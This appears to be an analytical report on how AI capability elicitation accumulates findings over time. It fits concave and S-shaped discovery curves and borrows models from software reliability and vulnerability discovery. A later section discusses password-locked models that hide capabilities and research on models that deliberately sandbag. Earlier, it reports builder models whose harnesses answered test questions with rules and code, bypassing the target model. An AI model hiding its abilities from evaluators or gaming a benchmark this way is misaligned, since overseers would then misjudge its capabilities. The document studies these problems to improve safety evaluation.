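In a 2026 comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates by eye that some models' time horizons initially grow as the fifth power of compute or faster. The length of tasks they can solve would then accelerate steeply at first, but the number of tasks solved need not. If tasks are spread evenly on a log scale of length, a horizon that grows as the fifth power of the budget adds the same number of tasks with every doubling of the budget, so the count of solved tasks would remain concave.

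### What a falling cost per success implies

Irregular measures the economics of an attack by cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. On subsets of difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that this cost first fell and then rose as the budget grew. AISI uses the lowest point to help choose a budget. The result is also evidence about the shape of the success curve, but the analysis below is an inference from it, not AISI's claim.

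Let p(B) be the share of runs that succeed within B tokens. If evaluators count the full budget for every run, the number of tokens per success is B/p(B). On a concave curve that starts at zero, earlier tokens add at least as much to the success rate as later ones, so B/p(B) never falls as the budget grows. A fall in tokens per success would therefore rule out a curve that is concave from zero.

But it would not imply a long slow start. With the evenly spread minimums described above, the compute per success falls only until the budget reaches eL, about 2.7 times the smallest minimum L, and then rises.

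The conclusion is weaker if runs stop when they succeed and evaluators charge only for the tokens used. Let r(s) be the chance of success on the next token for a run that has used s tokens without succeeding:

r(s) = p′(s)/(1 − p(s))

The cost per success is then

∫₀ᴮ(1 − p(s))ds / p(B)

The number of tokens used per success equals one divided by the average of r, the chance of success per token, over all the tokens used. It falls only when r(B) is above that average, so r must have risen for a while. But the success curve can still be concave, as it is in the inflection S-shaped model when β = 1. With a ceiling of 100%, the number of tokens used per success on that curve falls by up to 31%.

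The weaker conclusion probably applies here, because Irregular and AISI both seem to calculate a run's cost from what it actually used. In one example in Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* (December 2025), the average run cost $3.81 and a successful run cost $2.87. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

Even with a constant r, the number of tokens needed per success can fall as the budget grows if each run requires a fixed amount of set-up, because runs with larger budgets succeed more often and each success therefore requires fewer set-ups. Suppose r is 5% per million tokens and setting up a run counts as the equivalent of 200,000 tokens. The average number of tokens needed per success then falls from 24.1 million at a budget of 1 million to 20.5 million at a budget of 10 million.

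Small samples can have a similar effect. The measured compute per success is infinite until the first success, so it must fall at that point even if r is constant. A fall is informative only if there are several successes at the lower budgets.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues provide a second test by dividing the same total budget of B tokens among one, two, five or ten independent runs. If the chance of success per token were constant at λ, the number of runs would make no difference. Ten runs of B/10 tokens would all fail with probability (e^(−λB/10))^10 = e^(−λB), which is also the chance that one run of B tokens fails. This holds for each task separately, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain an advantage for long runs.

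One long run did better than ten short ones until the total budget reached 5–10 million tokens on TerminalBench, 9–10 million on FrontierMath and 23–30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Ten short runs moved ahead at much smaller budgets on the two question-answering benchmarks, at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. In a similar comparison in *EdgeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 on average across 17 tasks with one 12-hour run and 36.1 with the best of six two-hour runs.

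This is better evidence of slow starts on individual tasks than the cost curves are. Part of the advantage may come from not having to read the files and explore the system again in each run, but that preparation is one reason a task starts slowly.

An evaluator who begins with short runs and later raises the token limit could therefore see many new solutions at once on tasks that need long runs. The discovery curve would steepen at that point even if the evaluator had learned nothing new about the model.

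## Whether evaluators find more as they learn a model

An agent's success can start slowly within a run even if nobody changes its setup. Evaluators also change the setup from week to week. For their discovery curve to be S-shaped, each hour of their work must at first become more productive faster than they run out of unsolved tasks. The best evidence would be a dated log of one team's work on one fixed model, with the hours spent and the tasks solved for the first time. Most published studies report less, such as a first and a last score, or the final scores of several teams.

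### First and last scores

A few weeks of elicitation can greatly raise a model's score. Earlier work on InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, had reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o. A team that included Petrov and Volkov reached 92% with the same model in five weeks, as they note in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). The paper also cites Project Naptime, in which simple changes to an agent raised success on two groups of security tests from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%.

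These are end points, and either a concave or an S-shaped curve can pass through two points. The table shows how the gain on InterCode-CTF would have been spread over the five weeks if the ceiling were 100%.

| Week | Gain on an exponential curve (points) | Gain on a delayed S-shaped curve (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 |
| 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |

The two curves differ by 11 points after the first week, which would probably be visible on a list of 100 tasks. A weekly score would therefore have been enough to favour one of them.

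METR's work on time horizons shows how long an elicitation campaign took but not how results changed during it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that third parties have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities than pre-deployment tests had measured. The earlier testers evidently stopped too soon, but that can happen whether the discovery curve is concave or S-shaped.

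### Comparing different amounts of effort

Petrov and Volkov also ran a contest in March 2025 in which AI agents had 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles. One team had spent about 500 developer-hours on its agent and another had spent 17, yet both solved 19 puzzles. This is only weak evidence that nearly all the gains come in the first few hours, because with 19 of 20 puzzles solved, the extra hours could hardly have improved the score. The 17 hours also leave out work that other people had already done, since the team adapted two existing agents, mostly by adjusting their prompts.

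Petrov and Volkov plot the puzzles solved over time and have published the data, so dated results exist for this contest. These results mainly show how quickly finished agents worked through the puzzles. An evaluator would have been learning earlier, during the hours spent designing the agents.

A week later, some of the same teams entered a larger contest with 62 puzzles. The 500-hour agent solved 20, while an agent that had solved 19 of 20 in the first contest solved only five. Petrov and Volkov, whose organisation had entered the second agent, explain that about two-thirds of the puzzles required interacting with external machines, and they had not designed its harness to do that. If they had kept working and fixed the harness, the agent might have solved many more puzzles at once after a slow start.

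Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, varied effort more systematically, but with AI models in place of human evaluators. A "builder" model wrote a harness to help a weaker target model, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what people believe and want. The builder could test its harness on 195 sample questions before the researchers ran it on 3,900 hidden ones. Without a harness, the target's average accuracy across four benchmarks was 0.488. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the builder, the target's accuracy rose with each increase in the builder's reasoning effort setting.

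The settings are called low, medium, high and extra-high. These names give the order of the results but not their spacing on an effort axis. The last two columns of the table use two invented sets of hours to show why the spacing matters.

| Builder's effort | Accuracy | Gain over the previous row | Gain per hour if the settings take 1, 2, 2.2 and 3.2 hours | Gain per hour if they take 4, 5, 5.1 and 6.1 hours |
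|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | 0.488 | | | |
| Low | 0.711 | 0.223 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Medium | 0.793 | 0.082 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| High | 0.807 | 0.014 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Extra-high | 0.856 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first set of hours makes the curve concave and the second makes it S-shaped. Any rising series of scores could fit either shape, depending on how the hours are spaced.

Qian and colleagues describe the returns to effort as diminishing, since the largest gain between settings is from low to medium. But the gain from high to extra-high is more than three times the gain from medium to high. With six runs at each setting, the medium-to-high gain is only about half its standard error, so it could easily be noise.

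It is also unclear how much of the improvement reflects what the target model, GPT-5.4-mini, can do. Builders often wrote code that answered questions without using the target's reasoning, and in one run with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting, rules and code answered every question. An evaluator shouldn't count those answers as findings about the target.

### Gains from one attempt to the next

The builders' test runs on the sample questions are closer to a discovery log, because each builder could revise its harness after seeing what went wrong. Builders made 4.9 test runs on average. The first recorded harness scored about 0.55 on the sample and the best about 0.77, averaged over the eleven builder settings.

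The plain prompt scored 0.49 on the full set of questions, so the first harness added about 0.06. The later harnesses added another 0.22 over about four more test runs, which is also roughly 0.06 per run. The gains are close to linear, with no sign of an early burst or a slow start, though an average over so few runs could hide either.

Two of the builders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 0.1, started with harnesses that scored 0.37 and 0.34, worse than no harness. Their best harnesses scored 0.71 and 0.56. These two records look like the slow start that a faulty setup would cause.

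Across all runs, the number of tests was only weakly correlated with final accuracy (0.17). Testing may still have helped, since a strong builder may need fewer tests than a weak one. Qian and colleagues plot each builder's average progress, but they carry forward the scores of finished runs, which flattens the later part of the curve and makes it look more concave.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried several ways to improve an agent built on one fixed model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. When they repeated attempts without changing the setup, the gains shrank as the number of attempts grew. Miller's concavity proof shows that this must happen under an unchanged setup, so the result is not evidence for or against learning.

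In another experiment, the model read the transcript of its last failed attempt at a task and revised its instructions before trying again. This solved more of the 36 test tasks than the same number of plain attempts. But with plain attempts, the rate per remaining finding falls as the easy tasks run out, and revision may have only slowed that fall. An S-shaped curve would require the rate to rise quickly. The published plot of results by number of attempts is not enough to tell whether it did.

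In the experiment closest to an evaluator's work, the model repeatedly redesigned the agent's whole workflow, using its scores on 54 development tasks. Wei and colleagues plot the best score so far after each redesign. The best score trends upwards, though the scores of individual designs varied a lot.

A plot of the best score so far tends to be concave even if evaluators learn nothing. If every design were an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the expected best score would rise by 0.56 standard deviations with the second design, 0.28 with the third and 0.18 with the fourth. A concave curve is therefore not evidence against learning. A curve that steepened at first would be better evidence of learning, as long as it was averaged over several campaigns.

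### How people find security flaws

Security researchers who look for flaws in new software have to learn an unfamiliar system, much as evaluators do. Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute the slow first phase of their three-phase model partly to this learning, as well as to low early interest. If a is the total number of flaws and k is a constant that sets the pace, the discovery rate is

m′(t) = k × m(t) × (a − m(t))

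and the discovery curve is

m(t) = a/(1 + aCe^(−akt))

where C depends on where the curve starts. The rate per remaining finding is k × m(t), so searchers become more effective in direct proportion to what they have already found. The curve is steepest when they have found half the total. It is the extreme case of Ohba's hidden-fault argument, in which testers can detect none of the faults at the start.

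The S-shaped model cannot start from zero flaws found, because the discovery rate would then stay at zero. The curve for Firefox 3.0 in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) has a total of 183 flaws and begins with about 12 already found on the day of release. The model is therefore a poor guide to the beginning of a search.

Nguyen and Massacci tested this model and seven others on 30 major releases of four web browsers. They refitted the models as each record grew and checked forecasts for the next three, six and twelve months. In the first year after release, a straight line did best. From month 13 to month 36, Alhazmi and Malaiya's model did best. Nguyen and Massacci recommend considering only S-shaped models for browsers of that age or older. An exponential curve was adequate only for three-month forecasts in the first year.

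Over a whole record, this favours an S-shaped curve, but the first year shows neither the marked acceleration of an S nor the early slowdown of a concave curve. Time is also measured in calendar months, so growing numbers of users and researchers could explain the S without any learning.

Nguyen and Massacci also show that combining two versions of Firefox in one record produces a trend that neither version has on its own. Pooling an evaluator's findings from successive AI models could have the same effect.

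In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. They compared the wait for the first publicly reported flaw with the wait between the first and the second. The first wait was longer in 431 releases (62%). They call this initial period a honeymoon. Its median length was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

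These figures give a rough estimate of how fast the search speeds up, if we assume that flaws arrive as a Poisson process and that the expected number grows as t^c, where t is the age of the release. The chance that the first wait is longer than the second is then 1 − 2^(−c). This is 50% if the discovery rate is constant (c = 1) and 75% at the start of a delayed S-shaped curve (c = 2). A figure of 62% implies that c is about 1.4, and so does the median ratio of 1.54. The discovery rate would then rise by only about 30% each time the age of the release doubled, so the slow start is mild.

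The effect disappears when the count includes flaws that were already public at release. In about a fifth of cases, the release was vulnerable to such a flaw. Including these cases reduced the median ratio to 1.0, which is what a constant rate of discovery would give. An elicitation team has a similar advantage if techniques from an earlier model work on a new one from the first day.

Clark and colleagues have some evidence that learning contributes to the honeymoon. Of the first flaws found, 77% also affected earlier versions, where nobody had noticed them, so they were probably not easy to find. The median ratio was almost twice as high for flaws in new code as for flaws in inherited code, which suggests that familiarity with the code shortens the honeymoon. They also cite work by Jonsson and colleagues in which students found flaws quickly after they had spent time learning a system.

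Clark and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the second flaw is found faster than the first. Finding the first flaw may teach people how to find similar ones, the tools built to find it may be reusable, or news of it may attract more searchers. The first two explanations involve learning, and the third involves extra effort. The dates of public reports can't distinguish between these explanations.

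Ordinary software bugs, by contrast, turn up fastest just after release, because users run into them by accident. Both patterns probably occur in elicitation. A first run with plain instructions is like ordinary use and should quickly reveal what the model does readily. Diagnosing a failure and building a scaffold to overcome it is more like hunting for a security flaw.

### Slow starts and fast starts

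The best-documented reason for a slow start in elicitation is a fault in the setup. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, and a software defect stopped many of the runs. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed only about 80% of its attempts with the two more structured scaffolds. The gap between its best and worst scaffold was 14 percentage points when the failed attempts counted as wrong, and 28 points when Starace left out the attempts that the defect had affected. Discoveries would speed up once an evaluator repaired such a defect. (The simplest scaffold also had different tools, so the gap isn't due to scaffold design alone.)

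Unfamiliarity with a model can matter too. In the same study, a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater helped Anthropic's models on the harder tasks but not Google's or OpenAI's models. A team that has tuned its methods on one company's models may therefore have to learn some new methods for another's.

There are also good reasons to expect a fast start. Many useful techniques are now routine, so experienced evaluators would bring them to a new model. All 57 harnesses that builders wrote for GPT-5.4-mini enforced a strict answer format, and 54 used a separate procedure for each benchmark. Improvements also tended to be larger where the target had more room to improve, with a correlation of 0.75. This is partly arithmetic, since a score of 95% can rise by at most five points, but it still means later work has less to gain.

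Carried-over skill can make the discovery curve concave instead of S-shaped. In the inflection S-shaped model, this happens when a team starts with at least half its eventual effectiveness. A team that tests a new version of a familiar model with a working harness probably meets this condition. It is much less likely to meet it with a new type of task, a new harness or a model from a different company. The same team could therefore produce an S-shaped curve in one campaign and a concave one in the next.

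### Testing evaluators on a model with a known total

Nobody knows how many findings are left in an ordinary model, so nobody can check the total estimated from a fitted curve. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a capability on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) adds a version that uses circuit-breaking to make the capability harder to unlock. Circuit-breaking trains the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent.

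To test discovery curves with such a model, one group would run it with the password on a list of tasks and count how many it solves. A second group would try to elicit the same solutions without the password, logging each first success and the effort spent. The groups must be separate because, as *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out, evaluators who know the password don't need to elicit anything. At several points in the campaign, an analyst would fit a concave curve and an S-shaped curve to the log and compare the total each predicts with the first group's count.

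A known total would also make learning easier to detect. To calculate h(t), the rate per remaining finding, an evaluator must know how many findings are left. On an ordinary model, the evaluator has to estimate that number from the discovery curve, whose shape is in doubt. Here, they could subtract the findings so far from the known total. A team would need about 26 findings in each half of a campaign to have an 80% chance of detecting that h(t) had doubled between the halves. Unequal difficulty would still lower h(t) over time, but the first group could help correct for this by measuring how often the model solves each task with the password.

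The known total is the number of tasks the model solves with the password under one particular setup. The model could solve more tasks with a better scaffold, so the second group would have to ignore solutions to tasks outside that total.

The design's main weakness is that one password hides everything. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* reports that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovers the hidden capability. Evaluators could therefore find almost nothing for weeks, then make nearly all their findings in a single day. The lock would cause this extreme S-shaped curve, so the curve would reveal little about how evaluators learn an ordinary model. Researchers could reduce the problem by hiding several groups of tasks behind different passwords, as long as unlocking one group did not unlock the rest.

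The choice of technique would also matter. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting recovered the hidden capability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-generation task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. A team limited to prompting might therefore see its discovery curve flatten far below the known total. Comparing the fitted total with the known one would be a useful test of how misleading a fit can be when it reflects only what one technique can reach.

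Results from locked models may also be too optimistic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which reports an exercise in detecting models that deliberately underperform, warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own. The exercise used ten models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate detection rates. A study of discovery curves would also need several teams, because researchers could not tell the usual course of learning from luck using one team's log.

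## How the wrong shape distorts the estimate of what remains

Fitting a curve of the wrong shape can make the estimate of how many findings remain far too high or far too low. We can measure the error by taking the finding times that one model predicts, fitting the other model to them, and comparing the estimated number of remaining findings with the true number.

### Fitting each curve to the other's findings

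Suppose the true total is 100 and the analyst fits each model by maximum likelihood. For both models, this makes the predicted mean finding time equal to the mean in the record. The estimated total is then the number found so far divided by the share of all findings that the fitted curve predicts by now. The table assumes a record with no random scatter.

| Found so far | Truly remaining | Estimate if the truth is a delayed S and the fit is exponential | Estimate if the truth is exponential and the fit is a delayed S |
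|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | no finite total | 7 |
| 75 | 25 | no usable total | 5 |
| 80 | 20 | 303 | 4 |
| 85 | 15 | 125 | 3 |
| 90 | 10 | 61 | 2 |
| 95 | 5 | 27 | 1 |

The exponential model overestimates the number of items remaining by a factor of 15 when 80 have been found, and still by a factor of five when 95 have been found. The delayed model underestimates it throughout, and its estimates are between a seventh and a fifth of the true number.

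The exponential curve is steepest at the start, so it cannot fit a search that starts slowly. A slow start makes the mean finding time late, which on an exponential curve implies that discoveries have hardly slowed down. The fit therefore gives a low b and a large pool of remaining findings. A concave record has an early mean from the outset, but on a delayed S-shaped curve the mean becomes early only once the curve has begun to flatten. Fitting a delayed S-shaped curve to a concave record therefore makes the search look nearly finished when it isn't.

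The number remaining equals the discovery rate divided by h(t), the rate per remaining finding, so an error in either distorts the estimate. When the true curve is a delayed S with 90 found, the exponential fit overestimates the current discovery rate by a factor of 1.8 and underestimates h(t) by a factor of 3.4, which makes the estimated remainder six times too high. When the true curve is exponential with 50 found, the delayed S fit underestimates the discovery rate by about 40% and overestimates h(t) by a factor of four.

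Most of the error therefore comes from h(t), which evaluators cannot observe directly. They can compare the fitted discovery rate with their recent findings, but this is a weak check. In the example with 90 found, the exponential fit predicts 5.8 findings in the last tenth of the campaign and the true curve predicts 3.6, a difference well within random scatter. The first tenth is a better check, because the exponential fit predicts 13 findings there and the true curve predicts 6. But in a search with a total of 20, that difference shrinks to between one and two findings.

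A fixed task list protects against overestimating how many tasks remain, but not against underestimating it. If the list has 24 tasks, nobody will believe that 300 remain, but an estimate of one looks reasonable even when the true number is five.

### What each model predicted for Tandem's first release

Wood's forecasts for Tandem's release 1 provide a test on real data. Testers found 100 defects in 20 weeks, and another 34 turned up in the following year. Wood expected this count to be close to the final one because later discoveries roughly balanced open reports that proved not to be new defects.

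| Model | Total predicted at week 10 | At week 14 | At week 20 | Remaining after week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed S-shaped | 71 | 91 | 102 | 2 |
| Yamada Rayleigh | 77 | 98 | 111 | 11 |
| Gompertz | 96 | 107 | 112 | 12 |
| Exponential | 98 | 129 | 133 | 33 |
| Yamada exponential | 152 | 204 | 213 | 113 |
| Pareto | 757 | 735 | 462 | 362 |
| *Actual count* | *75 found* | *93 found* | *100 found* | *34* |

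The first three models are S-shaped, and all of them predicted too few defects. (The Yamada Rayleigh model assumes that testing effort rises and then falls.) The delayed model did worst, which fits the earlier finding by Malaiya, Karunanithi and Verma that it generally forecasts poorly. Its error also roughly matches the earlier calculation, by which a delayed fit should estimate about 6 defects remaining out of 134 when 75% have been found on a truly exponential curve.

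Tandem could have rejected the delayed model halfway through testing, because it predicted totals smaller than the number testers had already found. At weeks 10, 12 and 14, it predicted totals of 71, 82 and 91, when testers had already found 75, 86 and 93.

This warning appeared only because Wood used least squares, which fits the closest curve overall and does not force it through the latest count. Maximum likelihood divides the count by a share smaller than one, so its total always exceeds the count. Fitted this way to the same data, the delayed model gives totals of about 82 at week 10 and 104 at week 20. These totals look sensible but leave only 7 and 4 defects to find, when the true numbers were 59 and 34. An analyst who uses maximum likelihood should therefore check how well the curve matches the start of the record. The week 20 fit implies about 9 defects in the first 968 hours, but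 testers found 24.

### The tail can matter more than the start

Rejecting the S-shaped models would not have settled how many defects remained in release 1, because the concave models' estimates at week 20 range from 33 (exponential) to 362 (Pareto). That difference of 329 defects is much larger than the 31 between the exponential and delayed S-shaped models. The Yamada exponential model, which is also concave, is 80 above the exponential.

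The concave models differ mainly in their tails, and a 20-week record contains little information about those. The exponential curve is a limiting case of the Pareto curve, so the best Pareto fit should be at least as close to the data as the best exponential fit. Yet the Pareto fit's estimate of the remainder was more than ten times too high.

Wood reports that the Weibull model and the Hossain-Dahiya model, which has the same formula as the inflection S-shaped model, gave exactly the exponential results at every date. The fitted values must have been c = 1 and β = 0, so neither fitted curve was S-shaped. This match may be weak support for the exponential, because it would be surprising if the best Weibull fit had c equal to exactly 1 at five different dates. Wood warns that the spreadsheet solver sometimes stopped at a local optimum, which may have happened here.

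Much of the apparent accuracy of the logarithmic model's prediction of 160 may come from the exponential model. The logarithmic model has no finite total, so Wood used the exponential model to estimate when testers would have found 90% of the remaining defects, then took the logarithmic model's count at that time.

Even with the exponential curve, the estimate depends on the fitting method. At week 20, least squares gave a total of 133 and maximum likelihood gave 122, so the estimated remainder was either 33 or 22. For release 4, the maximum likelihood confidence interval was roughly three times as wide as the predicted remainder. Such an interval is calculated on the assumption that the exponential model is right, so it does not account for differences between models.

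### Stopping during a slow start

Suppose that 20 tasks are within reach, discoveries follow a delayed S-shaped curve with b = 0.1 a week, and the team stops once it expects less than one finding every two weeks. The discovery rate is

m′(t) = 0.2te^(−0.1t)

The rate starts at zero and takes 3.6 weeks to reach 0.5 a week, so the team could stop at any time in those weeks, with about one finding made and 19 to go. The rate peaks at 0.74 a week in week 10. The rule was meant to stop the team after 21.5 weeks, when the rate falls below 0.5 again and the team has made between 12 and 13 findings.

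If discoveries instead follow an exponential curve with the same total and b, the rate starts at two a week and drops below 0.5 only once, after 13.9 weeks, with 15 findings made.

Evaluators see only the findings, not the expected rate, which makes an early stop more likely. On the delayed curve, the chance of finding nothing in the first fortnight is 70%, compared with under 3% on the exponential curve. The chance that at least one of the first two fortnights yields no findings is 83% on the delayed curve. Even when discovery on that curve is fastest, a fortnight is empty nearly a quarter of the time, so one empty fortnight is a poor reason to stop at any stage.

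A minimum campaign length would prevent the early stop, but the team has to choose it without knowing b. If b were 0.05, the discovery rate would never exceed 0.37 a week, so it would always be below the team's threshold, although the team could still discover all 20 tasks.

### Release times under each curve

The threshold of 0.5 a week can come from Goel and Okumoto's three costs: c₁ for fixing a fault during testing, c₂ for fixing it after release, and c₃ for each unit of testing time. If the software stays in use long enough for all its faults to appear, the expected cost of releasing it at time T is

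C(T) = c₁m(T) + c₂(a − m(T)) + c₃T

This cost stops falling when the discovery rate drops to c₃/(c₂ − c₁). A threshold of 0.5 faults a week therefore means that catching a fault before release saves the cost of two weeks of testing.

In their 1989 paper on release times, Yamada and Osaki work out the solution for the exponential model. If the initial discovery rate, ab, is above the threshold, the best release time is

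T₀ = (1/b) ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

If the initial rate is at or below the threshold, the best policy is to release at once without testing. This makes sense for a concave curve, but the initial rate on a delayed S-shaped curve is always zero, so applying the same condition would mean never testing anything. Yamada and Osaki list the S-shaped models in their paper but do not apply this condition to them.

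For an S-shaped curve, the discovery rate usually equals the threshold at two times. Cost rises until the first, falls until the second, and then rises again, so the second is the only sensible time to release once testing has begun. Releasing then is better than not testing at all only if the average discovery rate up to that point is above the threshold.

In the 20-task example, the average rate up to week 21.5 is 0.59 a week, so the campaign is worthwhile. But the average does not reach the threshold of 0.5 until almost week 9. A manager who compared costs and benefits in week 8 would correctly conclude that the campaign had lost money so far, even though continuing was still the right decision. If the threshold were between 0.60 and 0.74 a week, the current rate would exceed it for a while, but the campaign would never pay for itself.

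Fitting an exponential curve to this example can lead the team to stop too early or too late. For about the first 27 weeks, the best exponential fit is a straight line with a slope equal to the team's average rate so far. That average is below 0.5 until almost week 9, so a team using the exponential rule before then would stop at once. A team using it after that would continue until about week 29, more than seven weeks too late.

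*Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) notes that Yamada and Osaki also studied release times for S-shaped models, subject to a minimum reliability or a cost limit. In *Software Reliability Model Selection Based on Deep Learning*, Tamura and Yamada (2016) calculated the cheapest release time for three software projects under several models, and their results show how much the choice of curve can matter on real data.

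| Project | Release time, exponential | Release time, delayed S-shaped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 22 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 678 | 74 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 117 | 29 | 4.0 |

When the models were fitted to the first 90% of the data, an S-shaped model gave the best forecast of the rest in all three projects. This was the delayed model in one project and a version with added random fluctuations in the other two. If the S-shaped models are right, the exponential model would have kept the testers working two to nine times too long, an error in the direction the earlier calculation predicts.

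Tamura and Yamada also note that the delayed model and its randomised version gave the lowest expected costs. For project 2, the delayed model gave 3,331 and the exponential model 16,873. But each model calculates the cost from its own estimate of the remaining faults, so a model that predicts few faults will give a low cost even if that prediction is wrong. Only the number of faults that appeared after release could show which choice was actually cheaper.

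Stopping the first time a rule is satisfied can be a mistake even on a concave record. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, refitted the exponential model every 500 time units to a record of 397 faults. They assumed costs of $100 for each fault found in testing, $15,000 for each found later and $20 per unit of testing time. They also assumed the software had no faults beyond these 397, which they acknowledge is unlikely.

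| Release time | Cost compared with the minimum | Faults not yet found |
|---|---|---|
| 30,500 (first recommendation) | 21% higher | about 112 |
| 51,000 (about 40 refits later) | 0.3% higher | about 58 |
| 79,397 (minimum cost, known only afterwards) | minimum | about 20 |

The last column is calculated from their costs. Nagaraju and Fiondella conclude that it may be better to wait until the model has recommended release several times in a row. In this example, waiting nearly eliminated the extra cost but still left almost three times as many faults as releasing on the cheapest date. Costs can be nearly equal over a wide range of release dates while the number of missed faults varies, which matters a lot if one of those faults is dangerous.

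Waiting for repeated recommendations would help with a slow start only if the wait outlasted it. In the 20-task example, the wait would have to be more than 3.6 weeks for a rule based on the true rate, and almost nine weeks for one based on the exponential fit.

### Stopping too early and too late

The two errors in the first table have very different consequences for a team deciding when to stop. Suppose 20 tasks are within reach, and the team stops when it estimates from its fitted curve that fewer than one remains to be found.

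A team that fits an exponential curve when the true curve is a delayed S works about 48% longer than it needs to. The extra work also corrects its estimate, since the exponential fit improves as the discovery record flattens. A team that fits a delayed S when the true curve is exponential stops after only 43% of the necessary effort, with between five and six tasks still unsolved. Because it collects no more data, it may not learn of its mistake until someone else solves those tasks.

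*Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) lists lost business opportunities as a cost of continued testing and customer dissatisfaction as a cost of release. In a safety evaluation, testing for too long wastes staff time and computation, and delays both useful products and the evaluation of other models. Stopping too early, for example before the late solves on the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, could lead a developer to release a model without safeguards against something it can do.

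The harm from stopping early depends on which capability is missed. Missing one more routine coding task hardly matters, but missing the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack could matter enormously. With a stopping rule that counts all findings equally, evaluators will either search too long for routine capabilities or stop too soon for dangerous ones, so they should probably set separate thresholds for separate kinds of task.

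Software engineers make a similar distinction. Kapur, Agarwala and Garg (1994), in *Bicriterion release policy for exponential software reliability growth model*, let the developer choose how to weight reliability against cost. In their example, the exponential model estimates 34 errors in total. With all the weight on cost, and a required 75% chance of running for two days without failure, the best release date is day 53. With all the weight on reliability, it is day 220, when the budget runs out and the chance of two days without failure is 90%. Releasing on day 220 instead of day 53 raises total cost by a quarter and reduces the expected number of remaining errors from about 25 to 9. Kapur and colleagues recommend putting the weight on reliability for systems such as nuclear reactors and heart monitors.

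In the delayed 20-task example, suppose that missing a finding is as bad as spending 50 weeks on evaluation, instead of two. The threshold falls from 0.5 findings a week to 0.02. The correct stopping time rises from 21.5 weeks to about 65, and the expected number of missed tasks falls from about 7 to 0.2. The lower threshold also nearly eliminates the false stop, because the discovery rate now rises above it within the first day.

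However, a very low threshold makes the decision depend on the tail of the curve. Take an exponential curve and a Pareto curve with k = 1, each with a total of 20 findings and an initial rate of two a week. The exponential rate falls to 0.02 a week after 46 weeks, with 0.2 findings remaining. The Pareto rate takes 90 weeks to fall that far, with two findings remaining. So for the most dangerous capabilities, knowing how many very hard findings there are may matter more than choosing correctly between a concave and an S-shaped curve.

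A stopping rule with a formal guarantee has the same problem. In *Buying with Exact Confidence*, Dalal and Mallows derive a rule that guarantees, at any chosen level of confidence, that no more than a given number of faults remain. The rule assumes that testers know the distribution of discovery times, which Dalal and Mallows consider typical when testing is an ongoing activity. Evaluators testing a new model with a new harness rarely know it.

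The wrong distribution can make such a guarantee very unreliable. Suppose there are 20 reachable tasks, finding times are exponentially distributed, and the campaign has run long enough to have a 90% chance of finding each task. A team that fitted a delayed distribution with the same mean finding time would estimate that chance at 98%. It would then calculate a 94% chance that it had missed no more than one task, when the true chance is 39%.

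*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that a prompt that produces no failures in a few samples may still have a real chance of producing one, and the same is true of successes on a difficult task. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that testing cannot uncover all of a model's unsafe capabilities, and that repeated rounds of testing and retraining do not provide dependable guarantees either. An estimate of zero remaining findings therefore cannot by itself justify leaving out safeguards, whichever curve it comes from.
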